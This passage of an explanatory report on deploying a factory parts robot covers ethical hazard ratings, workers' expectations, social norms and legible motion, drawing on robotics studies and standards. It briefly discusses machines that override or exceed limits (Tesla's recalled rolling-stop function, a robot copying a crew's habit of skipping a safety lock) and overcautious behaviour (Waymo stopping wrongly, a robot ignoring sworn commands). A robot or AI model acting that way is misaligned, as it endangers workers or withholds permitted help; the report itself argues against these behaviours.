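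For example, a worker might say she values being able to pause for breath between two assemblies, which could lead to a requirement that she may postpone any delivery without giving a reason. A team using BS 8611 would reach the same result only if somebody identified workers' loss of control over their pace as a hazard. Starting from values takes longer, however, and ranking values is no less subjective than rating risks. The approach suits a manufacturer designing a new robot better than a factory that has bought one and can change only its routes, settings and schedule. Such a factory could still begin its hazard workshop by asking workers what they would hate to lose.

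China is moving towards common rules for all humanoids. In February 2026 a technical committee of its industry ministry released a standards system whose sixth and last part covers safety and ethics across a robot's whole life, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Yin Chengxin, of the committee's secretariat, told Yang (2026) that the aims include making risks identifiable and responsibility traceable, from development to retirement. Committee officials also want rules on when a robot may decide alone and when people should intervene, according to China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026).

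The system is a plan for writing standards, so a factory can't follow it as it can BS 8611. The nearest equivalent may come from a draft of August 2026, which calls for standards on social-impact assessments, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The mandatory ethics standard that the ministry proposed in December, one of nine, would require a button that switches off a robot's emotional mode and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives the drafting time as 18 months.

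An inspector can easily check for such a button, which is an advantage over BS 8611. But these rules mainly address companion robots and wouldn't help a worker who feels hurried. The science ministry's guidelines of 30 November suit a workplace better. Under them, developers of highly autonomous robots should define the points at which a person has to confirm a decision, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D*. The factory's role specification similarly lists what the parts robot must hand to a person.

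### How far to trust an assessment

Two careful teams could rate the same robot differently. Winfield and colleagues concede that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust. In the assessment of the parts robot, misplaced trust scores 3, a medium hazard. If a team member remembers a dropped tray from a previous job and raises the likelihood from 1 to 2, the score doubles to 6 and the hazard becomes high.

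Ratings of ethical hazards are estimates, as are safety engineers' ratings of likelihood. They only have to be good enough to decide what to fix first, as long as the team goes on to fix the other hazards in turn. A low rating is a bad reason to do nothing, since it may be no more than one person's opinion. Team members can reduce this problem by writing down their scores before they discuss them. If one member gives pace pressure a 2 and another gives it a 6, the reason for the difference will be more useful than the average.

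Subjective ratings are more worrying when the people at risk don't help make them. No children helped assess RoboTed, and Winfield and colleagues themselves argue that design teams can't rely on their own judgement. They recommend involving users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to help ask the right questions.

Inviting workers may not be enough, because someone who fears that her manager is watching her is unlikely to say so in front of him. A worker on a temporary contract has even more reason to keep quiet. The workers could meet without managers, rate the hazards anonymously and have an elected representative present the results. Cleaners and the maintenance crew should take part, since they encounter the robot in places where the assembly workers don't. If the workers rate a hazard higher than the managers do, the team should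 use the workers' rating until it has checked which is right. Losing a few hours of production costs much less than rebuilding eight benches later.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody has shown that these assessments reduce harm. McGinn and colleagues counted effects, risks and measures. Menon and colleagues recorded hazards and asked participants for their opinions, and RoboTed was hypothetical. None of these studies compared people's stress, privacy or skill with and without an assessment.

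Some measures hardly need testing. If the robot's log contains no bench numbers, nobody can use it to rank the workers. Other measures could easily fail. The monthly shift in the store, for example, may be too rare to keep workers' knowledge fresh. The factory could test the racks by installing them at four of its eight benches first and comparing the workers' ratings of time pressure a month later. Eight benches are too few to prove much, but similar results from many factories would be stronger evidence.

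Yin told Yang that the Chinese committee plans a database of accidents as part of its safety supervision. Such a database could also help to test BS 8611 if it included cases like a worker asking for a transfer because she felt watched, as well as physical injuries like a broken toe.

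## Finding out what people expect of the robot

Wrong expectations cause at least two of the hazards in the parts robot's assessment: fear of its arm and misplaced trust in its gripper. So far the team has only guessed what the worker at the bench expects, and it would be better to find out.

"Expect" can mean to predict that something will happen or to think that it should. If a robot reached across a worker yesterday, she may expect it to do so again in the first sense and expect it not to in the second. People flinch or drop things when their predictions are wrong, and get annoyed and complain when the robot does something they think it shouldn't. A question like "Did the robot behave as you expected?" mixes the two meanings, so a worker who now predicts that the robot will behave badly would answer yes when it does.

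### Four methods

Researchers mostly use four methods, and a factory could use any of them:

| Method | Example for the parts robot | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Ask people in writing what the robot should do when a worker's hands are busy | Covers many people and situations cheaply, and can be anonymous | People answer about whatever robot they imagine |
| Judged videos | Show the same delivery at two speeds and have people rate both | Everyone judges the same behaviour, and the team can change one detail at a time | A viewer isn't in the arm's way and has no work to finish |
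| Laboratory task | Have people assemble something while the robot brings the parts | The team can measure what people do, such as how long they wait | Sessions are short, the robot is a novelty and the volunteers have no quota |
| Workplace observation | Watch the benches for several weeks | People have real deadlines, colleagues and habits | It is slow, and so much differs between workplaces that causes are hard to separate |

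The first two are better for finding out what people think a robot should do, and the last two for finding out what they will put up with. Only observation over weeks or months can show how expectations change as people get used to the robot.

### Matching the robot's manner to its task

*Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation* (Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, 2003) tests two competing ideas about how a robot should look and behave. One is that a robot should be cheerful, since people generally respond well to cheerful people. The other is that its looks and manner should match the seriousness of its task.

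In the first of three studies, people compared pairs of drawings of robot heads and chose the one that better suited a given job. They mostly picked humanlike heads for jobs such as museum guide, retail clerk and hospital food carrier, and machinelike heads for security guard, lab assistant and customs inspector. The pattern was clear for feminine heads and weaker for masculine ones. If the pattern also held for real robots in a factory, the parts robot could look a little friendlier than the same robot working as a quality inspector.

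The other two studies measured behaviour. A robot asked people to do some exercises, speaking either playfully or seriously. They exercised for 53 seconds with the serious robot and 25 with the playful one, which they also rated as less smart and slightly more obnoxious. The last study added a task meant to be fun, inventing recipes from jellybean flavours, and on that task people complied more with the playful robot. This reversal is the best evidence for matching the robot's manner to the task, because a general dislike of the playful voice can't explain it.

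Compliance is an awkward measure for a workplace, though. A manner that gets people to exercise twice as long might also get them to work through their break, which some employers would welcome more than the workers would. The factory should instead measure whether people find the robot's manner suitable and can work well beside it.

Matching also seems to matter for AI systems that only give advice. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people's trust depended on how well the system's communication style suited the severity of the situation, not simply on whether it seemed friendly or logical.

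By this standard, an industrial arm that makes small talk looks like a poor match. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, tested such an arm with 58 people, who each built a structure out of plastic pipes and asked the arm for some of the pieces. The arm only confirmed requests with half of the participants, while with the rest it also chatted, using a language model that had some information about their interests.

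All 29 people in the second group answered the arm's small talk. Seventeen asked it questions, and 19 kept talking after they had requested the last pipe. The second group reported much more rapport with the robot than the first group did. They also took longer to finish, but the extra time was idle, as both groups spent about the same time working. One participant said that talking and working "don't really distract from one another", but the group's times suggest otherwise. This is a good reason to time people as well as interview them.

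Despite the rapport, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how bored they were or in how much they wanted to go on working with the robot. Some participants felt obliged to reply, and one felt bad about stopping the conversation even though the task was over. Pineda and colleagues excluded five of their 70 recruits because the speech software struggled with their accents, so the study may make talking robots look better than they are. A factory can't exclude workers for that reason, and a talkative robot would probably annoy those workers most.

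Still, some workers want company. Pineda and colleagues cite interviews in which assembly-line workers worried that robots would leave them with less human contact and more boredom, and other research in which robot operators wished they could chat with their machines. Pineda and colleagues suggest that small talk could happen at the start or end of a shift. That would suit the parts robot better than chatting during deliveries, when the person it is visiting is busy.

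### The same robot on different wards

How staff receive a robot also depends on the work it interrupts. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the post-partum units, where mothers stay after giving birth, made the robot part of their routine, but staff on the medical units resisted it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions, and traffic and clutter on their units blocked the robot's path.

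Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* summarises some of the reasons. Critical situations were less common in the post-natal unit, so staff had fewer demands to manage at once, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen onto the robot. Where nobody has that job, loading the robot is one more task for people who are already busy, and they are unlikely to welcome it.

Surveying all the hospital staff as one group could have produced an average that described neither kind of unit. A factory can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If four benches do delicate wiring and four bolt frames together, the wiring benches may resemble the medical units, and the team should report the two groups' answers separately. The hospital study can't show how much each difference mattered, because the units differed in patients, corridors and staffing all at once. Nobody knows, for example,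 whether clearing the corridors would have been enough.

### How expectations change

People may also change their minds about a robot after a few months. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, ran a robot snack delivery service in a workplace for four months, and each employee could use it for two months. Employees came to see the robot as more than a delivery person. Its visits also affected how they behaved around each other, leading to politeness, protectiveness towards the robot, comparisons between colleagues and even jealousy, which a questionnaire on the first day would probably not have covered.

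Two studies in health and social care also followed robots into ordinary use. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Välkky’s voyage on to a hospital ward*, observed the trial of a remotely operated care robot on a working neurological ward in Finland, from the first expectations to what they call "robocentric nursing care". *Studying robots outside the lab*, based on two years of observing a South Korean robot in Danish elderly care, argues that designers can't control how people end up using their robots. Neither workplace is much like a factory, but both studies give reason to ask workers again after the robot has arrived.

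### Pace, waiting and the person being helped

Livanec, Londoño and colleagues (2025) show in *Designing for Difference* how difficult it is to work out the right behaviour for each kind of person in advance, instead of asking people. They made 28 videos of a robot helping someone to unpack a shopping basket in a kitchen, combining seven robot behaviours with four partners: a young woman, a young man, a man on crutches and an older woman. Each of 112 online participants in the United States rated seven videos. The participants knew that the robot was played by a person in a bodysuit, who imitated a gripper arm on wheels.

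The order in which the robot worked mattered much more to these viewers than its speed. Ratings were 15 to 17 points lower, on a scale with a maximum of 66, when the robot put away all the items on its own side first and left its partner waiting. The robot did nothing else rude in that version. The other versions, which ranged from one item at a time to everything at once, scored about the same overall.

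Before the study, a team that included roboticists, a psychologist and an anthropologist predicted how acceptable each combination would be. Of its eight hypotheses about the robot's behaviour, one held, three held in part and four failed. For example, the team expected viewers to object when the robot piled everything up at once in front of the older woman or the man on crutches, but viewers didn't rate this significantly lower than delivering one item at a time. If specialists who had helped make the videos were wrong this often, a factory's engineers shouldn't rely on their own guesses about what workers will find acceptable.

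The method may partly explain why the predictions failed, however. A viewer doesn't feel the pressure of groceries piling up, and crutches make little difference to a task that people do mainly with their hands. To learn how a factory robot should adapt to different workers, researchers would need to look at differences that affect the job, such as height, hearing or grip.

Livanec and colleagues also report that people preferred a robot that handed items over to one that put them on the table, with average ratings of 54.7 and 48.0 points. These averages exaggerate the preference because the table videos included a version in which the partner had to wait, and the handover videos had no equivalent. That version accounts for about half of the gap. When the researchers compared two matching behaviours with and without a handover, the handover explained less than 2% of the variation in ratings.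 This mildly supports the factory's plan to have the parts robot leave trays on a rack, since people may not miss the handover much.

Half the participants drew a mind map of their thoughts and feelings about working with robots before they saw any videos. The mind map made no significant difference to their ratings overall, and 22% of the people recruited for that group dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. The factory can probably skip such exercises. The introduction that everyone read, which said that social robots "operate as a teammate", may have had more influence, but Livanec and colleagues did not test whether it contributed to the generally high ratings.

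The seven people who tried OfficeMate, the office robot, shared a room with it, and some noticed things that a video might not convey. Pan and colleagues report that four found its movements, particularly those of its arm, hard to anticipate, which raised safety concerns. At least one of the four also complained that the robot was too slow. A slow arm can still be unpredictable, so slowing the parts robot might annoy people without reassuring them. Others mentioned noise and badly timed jokes, and two stressed that the robot should choose the right time to suggest a break.

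### Whether people judge robots by the same moral norms

Under its specification, the parts robot stays where it is and sounds a tone if it needs help and nobody answers. People might accept this from a new colleague but not from a robot. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared what people expect of humans and robots in a much more dramatic situation, using two online experiments with 316 people. In the scenario, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or a repair robot, can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

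Later research supports the finding about blame better than the finding about what the robot should do. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, ran two experiments, the second with 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. In that experiment, saving the four meant opening a chute, which would kill one miner. These were the results:

| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
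| Japanese participants who found it permissible to act | 51% | 40% |
| American participants who found it permissible to act | 55% | 57% |
| Average blame for acting, both countries | 42 | 41 |
| Average blame for not acting, both countries | 24 | 14 |

The Americans held the robot and the human to the same norm, as they had in other replications. Across the two countries, participants still blamed the robot somewhat more than the human for doing nothing. A randomly chosen participant who judged the robot's inaction would have assigned more blame than a randomly chosen participant who judged the human's about 60% of the time. Among the Americans alone, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, although earlier studies with more than 3,000 Americans had found the same pattern.

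These figures also leave out everyone who refused to judge the robot morally. Among participants in the second experiment who read about a robot, 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans refused. Some said it was just a robot, and others blamed its designers. Many workers will probably react the same way when the parts robot fails to do what they expect, and under the Principles of Robotics they would be right.

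Appearance affects blame too. In *Which robot am I thinking about?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) found the difference in blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. This is a problem for surveys that only describe a robot in words, because two people can give different answers simply by picturing different machines.

One possible explanation is that people judge machines by results and other people more by their intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports this conclusion from more than 80 experiments. If this is right, a robot that blocks a worker's view to deliver on time will get little credit for trying to be punctual.

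But judging by results can't be the whole explanation, because people don't always want a robot to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants. In the first, people preferred a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident to a robot that rescued the two people who had caused it. People accepted either choice from a human lifeguard, according to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*. In another eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) found that people were less willing to accept euthanasia decisions from AI systems and robots than from human doctors (*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*). According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, the evidence on blaming machines is mixed and depends strongly on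 context.

The practical lesson from the stories about runaway trains is that the team can't assume workers will judge the robot as they would judge a colleague, so it should ask them about both. The team shouldn't use those stories to derive a rule for a parts robot.

### How much of this applies to a factory

None of these experiments took place in a working factory or warehouse. Pineda and colleagues mainly recruited university students and employees, with an average age of 25, for sessions of about 45 minutes. OfficeMate's seven testers were also students and staff, and participants viewed the moral dilemmas and kitchen videos on a screen. Unlike a volunteer, an assembly worker who finds the robot irritating will have to see it again the next day.

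This causes errors in both directions. People are probably more interested in talking to a new robot than they would be after a month, and probably less uneasy about its arm when they see it on video than they would be at the bench. The mix of participants also matters. *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive* describes two online experiments that retested an earlier result about polite robots on a more varied sample, because the original participants had been too similar. As the title indicates, gender made more difference than age.

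Some findings are still solid enough to use. Studies using different tasks and measures support the idea that a robot's manner should fit its task. Fewer studies support the influence of people's own work, but those studies observed staff doing their normal jobs, and the explanation is plausible. The evidence on familiarity shows that reactions change over months, but it isn't good enough to predict how they will change in a given factory. Particular numbers, such as how long a robot should wait, don't transfer to other settings.

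### A procedure for the parts robot

The factory has one advantage over all these researchers, which is that it doesn't need a sample. It has eight benches, so it can ask everyone who works at them. A procedure that takes a few hours of each person's time could look like this:

1. Watch people deliver parts for a shift before the robot arrives. Note when they wait, where they put the tray and what makes someone look up in annoyance.
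2. Ask all the assembly workers, including temporary staff, and also the dispatcher, the technician, the cleaners and two or three visitors such as the electrician. Someone other than their manager should do the asking.
3. Act out about eight situations at a real bench, with the technician steering the robot by remote control and the arm at its normal speed. They should include ordinary ones, such as a worker with both hands busy, and a few rare ones, such as a person lying on the floor.
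4. After each situation, have everyone write down separate answers to three questions before they discuss it: what did you think the robot would do, what should it have done, and what should a person have done in its place?
5. Repeat the questions after a week and again after three months, and watch the benches in between. If someone says that the robot is no trouble but always moves her stool when it comes, believe the stool.

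The situations should include some in which the right answer isn't obvious. Everybody will agree that the robot shouldn't hit people, so the team learns nothing from asking about that. The team learns more by asking about a worker who is studying a wiring diagram with her hands still, because half of her colleagues may think she is free.

As with the hazard ratings, the reasons for a disagreement are more useful than an average. The team should therefore record how many people gave each answer, along with their jobs and reasons:

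| Situation | What the robot should do | Who disagrees, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Her hands are busy | Leave the tray on the rack and go: 8 of 8 workers | The dispatcher wants a signal that she has seen it |
| She is reading a diagram, hands still | Deliver as usual: 5. Stay away until she looks up: 3 | All three work at the wiring benches, where losing their place means starting again |
| It meets someone in a narrow aisle | Stop: 4. Keep going slowly on its own side: 4 | Those who want it to keep going say they can walk round it more easily if it doesn't hesitate. The electrician and both cleaners want it to stop. |
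| A worker reaches for a heavy tray | Refuse to hand it over: 6. Hand it over: 2 | The two find lifting from the rack harder on their backs |

The answers in this table are invented, but they show why the workers' reasons matter. Preferences about the diagram depend on the kind of work, so the robot could satisfy everyone by behaving differently at the wiring benches. The two workers with bad backs might need a higher rack. The disagreement about the aisle is harder to resolve because four workers want one thing, four want the other, and the robot can't do both. The team should keep that disagreement and the reasons on each side in the record for whoever has to choose the rule.

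## Deciding which social norms the robot should follow

Four workers want the parts robot to stop when it meets someone in a narrow aisle, and four want it to keep going. The team could let a majority decide, copy what people already do in the aisle, or leave the choice to an expert. Any of these methods can build a bad norm into the robot, because people maintain norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the norms are good.

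### How norms work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of those reasons. A worker follows a norm because she believes that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them expect her to follow it too (a normative expectation). She may also believe that they will punish her if she doesn't, even if the punishment is only a sharp look. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person.

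Her willingness to wait is therefore conditional. She waits until a colleague's hands are free, but she would probably stop if everyone else started reaching across. A norm also differs from a convention such as walking on the right, which is in her own interest once others do it. Waiting slows her down, so she has a reason to leave it to others.

Bicchieri uses game theory to explain how a norm overcomes this temptation. Suppose two workers often bring each other parts, and each can either wait or interrupt. The table ranks the outcomes for one of them, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

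| Outcome | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2 | 1 |
| She interrupts, he waits | 1 | 3 |
| She waits, he interrupts | 4 | 4 |
| Both interrupt | 3 | 2 |

Without a norm, each person does better by interrupting, whatever the other does, so both interrupt and both get their third-best outcome. With a norm, each prefers to wait if the other waits and to interrupt if the other interrupts. Either pattern can then sustain itself, so a good norm can collapse once people stop expecting each other to follow it.

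Social pressure doesn't work on a robot, which has no wish to fit in and doesn't mind disapproval, so somebody has to choose its norms.

### The case for following norms

As Malle argued, people can predict a robot more easily if it follows their norms. If everyone in the factory keeps to the right, including the robot, a cleaner coming round a corner knows which side it will be on. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this argument to a robot designed to preserve people's power to reach their own goals. Most people act on the expectation that others will follow norms, so a robot that broke one would cause harm or confusion and leave people with less power. A robot designed to preserve that power would therefore tend to follow norms even if nobody had programmed them in. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis, and only for norms that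 generally help people to reach their goals.

Driverless cars provide some evidence about coordination. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of these the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Most of the 78 crashes were the other driver's fault, and Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so these crashes are no reason to make the cars drive like people. But when a Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, for instance stopping in the wrong place.

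Norms also affect whether people accept a robot. Staff on the busy hospital wards resisted a delivery robot partly because it interrupted them, and they might have been more receptive if it had waited at the right times.

*NormAct* (2026) tests whether an AI agent reaches its goal and whether it follows an unspoken social norm on the way. An agent that takes a ball from a bedroom it shouldn't enter passes on the goal but fails on the norm. The scoring has no category for an agent that rightly ignores a bad norm.

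### Seven troubles

The philosophers Coggins and Steinert describe seven problems with treating social norms as good behaviour for robots to learn, an assumption they think many researchers make.

Norm bias arises because people tend to notice only the norms of their own group. Suppose the team programs the parts robot to release a tray once the worker looks at it, since that is how colleagues hand things over. The robot would then fail to release the tray to an autistic worker who avoids eye contact. Adapting to each person can make the bias worse. RAILS's *What’s appropriate?!*, a blog post by Lena Fiedler of the Technical University of Berlin, gives the example of a robot that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English.

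Experts who choose norms for other people's own good risk being paternalistic. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. On a factory floor this would be dangerous as well as patronising, since a worker with her sleeve caught in the gripper may well swear when she tells the robot to stop.

Letting the users vote avoids paternalism but allows a tyranny of the majority. If one worker changed her mind about the aisle, the vote would be five to three for the robot to keep going. The two cleaners would have no vote, although they want the robot to stop and probably spend more time in the aisle than anyone else.

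A vote can also mislead because of pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they dislike because each thinks the others support it. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Workers might similarly work through their tea break because everyone else seems happy to. If the robot learned from this to deliver during the break, its arrival would look like further evidence that people are supposed to work then.

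Sometimes everyone knows that a norm is bad but follows it out of habit, which Coggins and Steinert call a path of least resistance. For example, a crew may believe in treating men and women equally but still take technical questions to the man at bench 2 when the woman at bench 3 is the team leader. A robot that learned by watching them would report damaged parts to him instead of to her.

Norms also become outdated. In early 2020, a robot that had learned to hand things over at close range would have continued to do so after people began staying two metres apart. Updating the robot's norms frequently helps only partly, because the first person to abandon a norm looks the same as someone who is merely breaking it.

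Finally, the robot can change the norms. Before it arrived, workers who ran short of screws borrowed some from the next bench and chatted. Once the robot brings everything, asking a colleague may start to seem like an imposition, and a new worker might never learn whom to ask for help. The robot could cause these changes, which nobody would have chosen, even if it followed every existing norm.

### Do the remedies work?

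Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-following robots. They suggest drawing on social science and political theory, updating the robot's norms over time, and involving users, including people from marginalised groups, in the design. They accept that technical measures alone can't solve many of the problems.

A robot's norms can become outdated, but if it updates them by watching people, it will also copy habits that they dislike or are trying to give up. When the robot notices a change in people's behaviour, it should flag the change for them to discuss instead of adopting it automatically.

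Focus groups have a similar weakness. Coggins and Steinert suggest asking people in discussions whether they truly endorse a norm, but someone who thinks only she dislikes it has little reason to say so in front of her colleagues. An anonymous ballot with two questions would work better: "Do you want this?" and "How many of your colleagues do you think want it?" If seven of the eight workers don't want trays during the break, but each guesses that only two of the eight feel that way, the team has found a norm that almost nobody supports.

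Including more people reduces bias but doesn't settle disagreements between them. Fiedler argues that robots should behave justly rather than reflect existing norms, and recommends designing for values such as fairness, privacy and well-being. This would rule out the robot that guesses people's language from their skin colour, but it wouldn't settle what a robot should do in the aisle, where both sides could claim to be fair. Fiedler also acknowledges that such approaches remain largely conceptual.

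### A crew that skips a safety step

A norm is harder to deal with when it is up to date and popular with everyone who follows it, but dangerous. Suppose trays sometimes jam in the parts robot's gripper. The written procedure is to press stop, wait for the arm to lock, free the tray and restart the robot, which takes 40 seconds. With about 15 jams a shift, this adds up to ten minutes. Instead, the crew reaches in whenever the arm pauses, and wants the robot to restart by itself as soon as the hand is out.

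This is a norm by Bicchieri's definition because everyone does it and expects the others to do it, and anyone who follows the full procedure holds up the line and is criticized for it. It is local, since the maintenance technicians in the same building always lock the arm. But the norm is wrong, because nothing guarantees that an unlocked arm will stay still while someone's fingers are in the gripper.

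The crew will probably reply that nobody has ever been hurt. Suppose one reach in 100,000 causes an injury. At 15 a shift and 250 shifts a year, the crew reaches in 3,750 times a year and has about an 83% chance of getting through five years unharmed. A hundred such crews would have nearly four injuries a year between them, yet most crews could honestly say that the shortcut had hurt nobody in five years.

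*Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes how an omitted safety step becomes normal practice if it doesn't lead to accidents, a process safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at a car parts factory in Alabama, entered a robot cell to deal with a sensor fault. The company had a written procedure for cutting the power, but neither she nor her colleagues inside had done so, and a robot arm started up and fatally injured her. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without cutting the power at least five times in the previous 15 minutes while supervisors watched, and supervisors had done it themselves twice.

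Such shortcuts seem to be common. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, by Germany's statutory accident insurers. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, at least temporarily. Where managers tolerated this, 36.8% of respondents reported that it had caused an accident, compared with 17.9% where managers did not. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, and a company that tolerates bypassed safeguards may be careless in other ways too, but the managers' attitude very probably makes some difference.

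Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the road is clear, and in 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to its driver-assistance software that let its cars do the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road safety regulator, a car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if every road there had a limit of 30 or less. The driver also had to have enabled the function, visibility had to be good, and the software had to detect no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". After meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function.

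Musk's defence isn't absurd, since those conditions are stricter than the ones many drivers apply. But a driver who rolls through a stop sign decides only for that junction, while Tesla decided in advance for thousands of cars. Programming the factory's robot to skip the lock would similarly make the crew's bad habit company policy.

Workers could also pick up the habit from the robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, surveyed 345 construction workers in China and found that they were more likely to imitate colleagues' routine violations than those forced by circumstances. Nobody knows whether workers would imitate a robot this way, but a new worker could easily take its behaviour as the official method.

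The robot should therefore stay still until someone restarts it. The crew's norm is still useful, because a shortcut that saves ten minutes a day suggests that the gripper jams too often or the procedure is too slow. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) argues that the key is to remove the incentive to bypass a safeguard by paying more attention to what users need. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) reports that German investigators who found bypassed safeguards asked the operators what they gained by bypassing them. If a better design cut the procedure from 40 seconds to five, skipping it would save the crew only 75 seconds a day.

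A poster about the correct procedure would probably achieve less. Bicchieri and Xiao told participants in a money-sharing experiment what earlier participants had done and what they had said people ought to do. When the two messages conflicted, only what others had done affected participants' choices. Sharing money in a laboratory isn't much like clearing a jam, but a supervisor who puts up the poster and then reaches into the gripper shouldn't expect others to follow the procedure.

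### An order of priority

The team needs a way to decide which consideration wins when they conflict. This order would work for most shared workplaces:

| Priority | Example for the parts robot | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law and physical safety | The arm stays locked until someone restarts it | The safety engineer, within the law |
| 2. People's rights | It never ranks workers by speed, even if most of them are curious | Nobody on someone else's behalf |
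| 3. Role duties | It serves all eight benches, even if a crew wants it to skip an unpopular newcomer | The production manager, after consulting the workers |
| 4. Local norms | It stays away from the wiring benches until the worker looks up | The people who work there |
| 5. Courtesy | It plays a quieter arrival tone for anyone who asks | Each person, for herself |

Harms near the top are generally harder to undo, and they fall on people who had no say in the local norm, such as the electrician. Rights come before role duties because otherwise a manager could bypass rights by rewriting the role. Role duties come before local norms because the factory has written the role down and people can object to it, whereas a local norm may have arisen without anyone deciding on it. Usually the robot can satisfy all five at once.

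Physical safety should have priority only until the risk is within the limits that the law and the safety assessment set. If any gain in safety outranked every right, the factory would have to install a camera that filmed every worker all day, even if it prevented only one bruise a decade. Once the risk is within those limits, the team should weigh any further reduction against the harm it would do to people's rights and work.

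Putting the law first can have silly results. Fiedler points out that German rules allow autonomous robots in traffic to make sounds only as warnings, so a delivery robot on the street may not say "hello" without a special permit. The greeting would be polite and would hardly hurt anyone. The company should still keep the robot silent until it has a permit, because otherwise it would be deciding for itself which laws are silly enough to break. It can campaign to change the rule in the meantime. The parts robot works indoors, away from traffic, so the factory can decide whether it greets people.

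Putting safety before people's rights is more controversial. Two of the workers want the robot to hand them heavy trays because lifting from the rack hurts their backs, while the other six think it should refuse in case someone drops one. The two could reasonably say that they should decide what is best for their own backs. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a web page on values in robot design, describes a continuing debate about whether greater safety justifies giving people less choice. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) takes a stronger position. It treats machines as tools that extend a person's will, so people should be able to make a machine violate a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it.

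That is a good rule for someone using her own robot at home. It is less convincing at work, where an employee may accept a risk because she is behind schedule, and where her consent doesn't release the employer from its safety duties. A falling tray could also hit somebody else. But refusing also does harm, because it makes two people lift in a way that hurts. The team should test whether the gripper can hand over heavy trays within the safety limits. If it can, the robot should follow the workers' choice, even though six colleagues object. If it can't, the robot should refuse, and the factory should raise the rack that week. Someone who puts personal choice above safety will still disagree.

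### Who takes part and when to revise

Who decides a norm should depend on its level of priority. The crew can't vote to drop the lock, and a majority can't vote away one person's privacy. But the people who work there should decide local norms, because they know the most about them and have to live with the result. Managers should overrule them only for a reason that ranks higher in the table.

The group that chooses the norms should include a safety engineer, along with the workers and other staff whom the team asked about their expectations. Someone should also speak for visitors, who won't be at the meeting. An elected representative of the workers should chair the meeting.

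In the aisle, such a group should have the robot stop. This would delay the four workers who want it to keep going by a second or two each time. If it kept going, the electrician and the cleaners might not know whether the machine coming towards them had detected them. The robot can't reliably tell a bystander from an experienced worker, so it needs a rule that suits both. After a month, the group should check whether people are bumping into the robot because it hesitates.

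Every local norm in the robot's software should have an owner, a written reason and an expiry date, perhaps a year away. The group should review the norm before then if there is a near miss, a complaint, a change of role or a new crew. Workers also need a way to raise problems without giving their names. The court that sentenced Elsea's employer after her death ordered the company to hold weekly inspections and set up anonymous reporting of safety concerns.

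## Making the robot's actions understandable

A robot can follow a well-chosen norm and still confuse people. If the parts robot stands still at the end of a bench, it may be waiting until the worker's hands are free, or it may have broken down. The worker should carry on if it is waiting and call the technician if it has broken down, but she can't tell which by looking at it.

Safety also depends on people being able to predict the robot, because they move according to what they think it will do. A worker who knows the arm is heading for the right-hand bin can safely reach into the left-hand one, but if she guesses wrong, she puts her hand in the arm's way.

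### Predictable and legible movement

A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect once she knows the robot's goal. It is legible if she can work out the goal quickly and confidently by watching. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found that the two can conflict.

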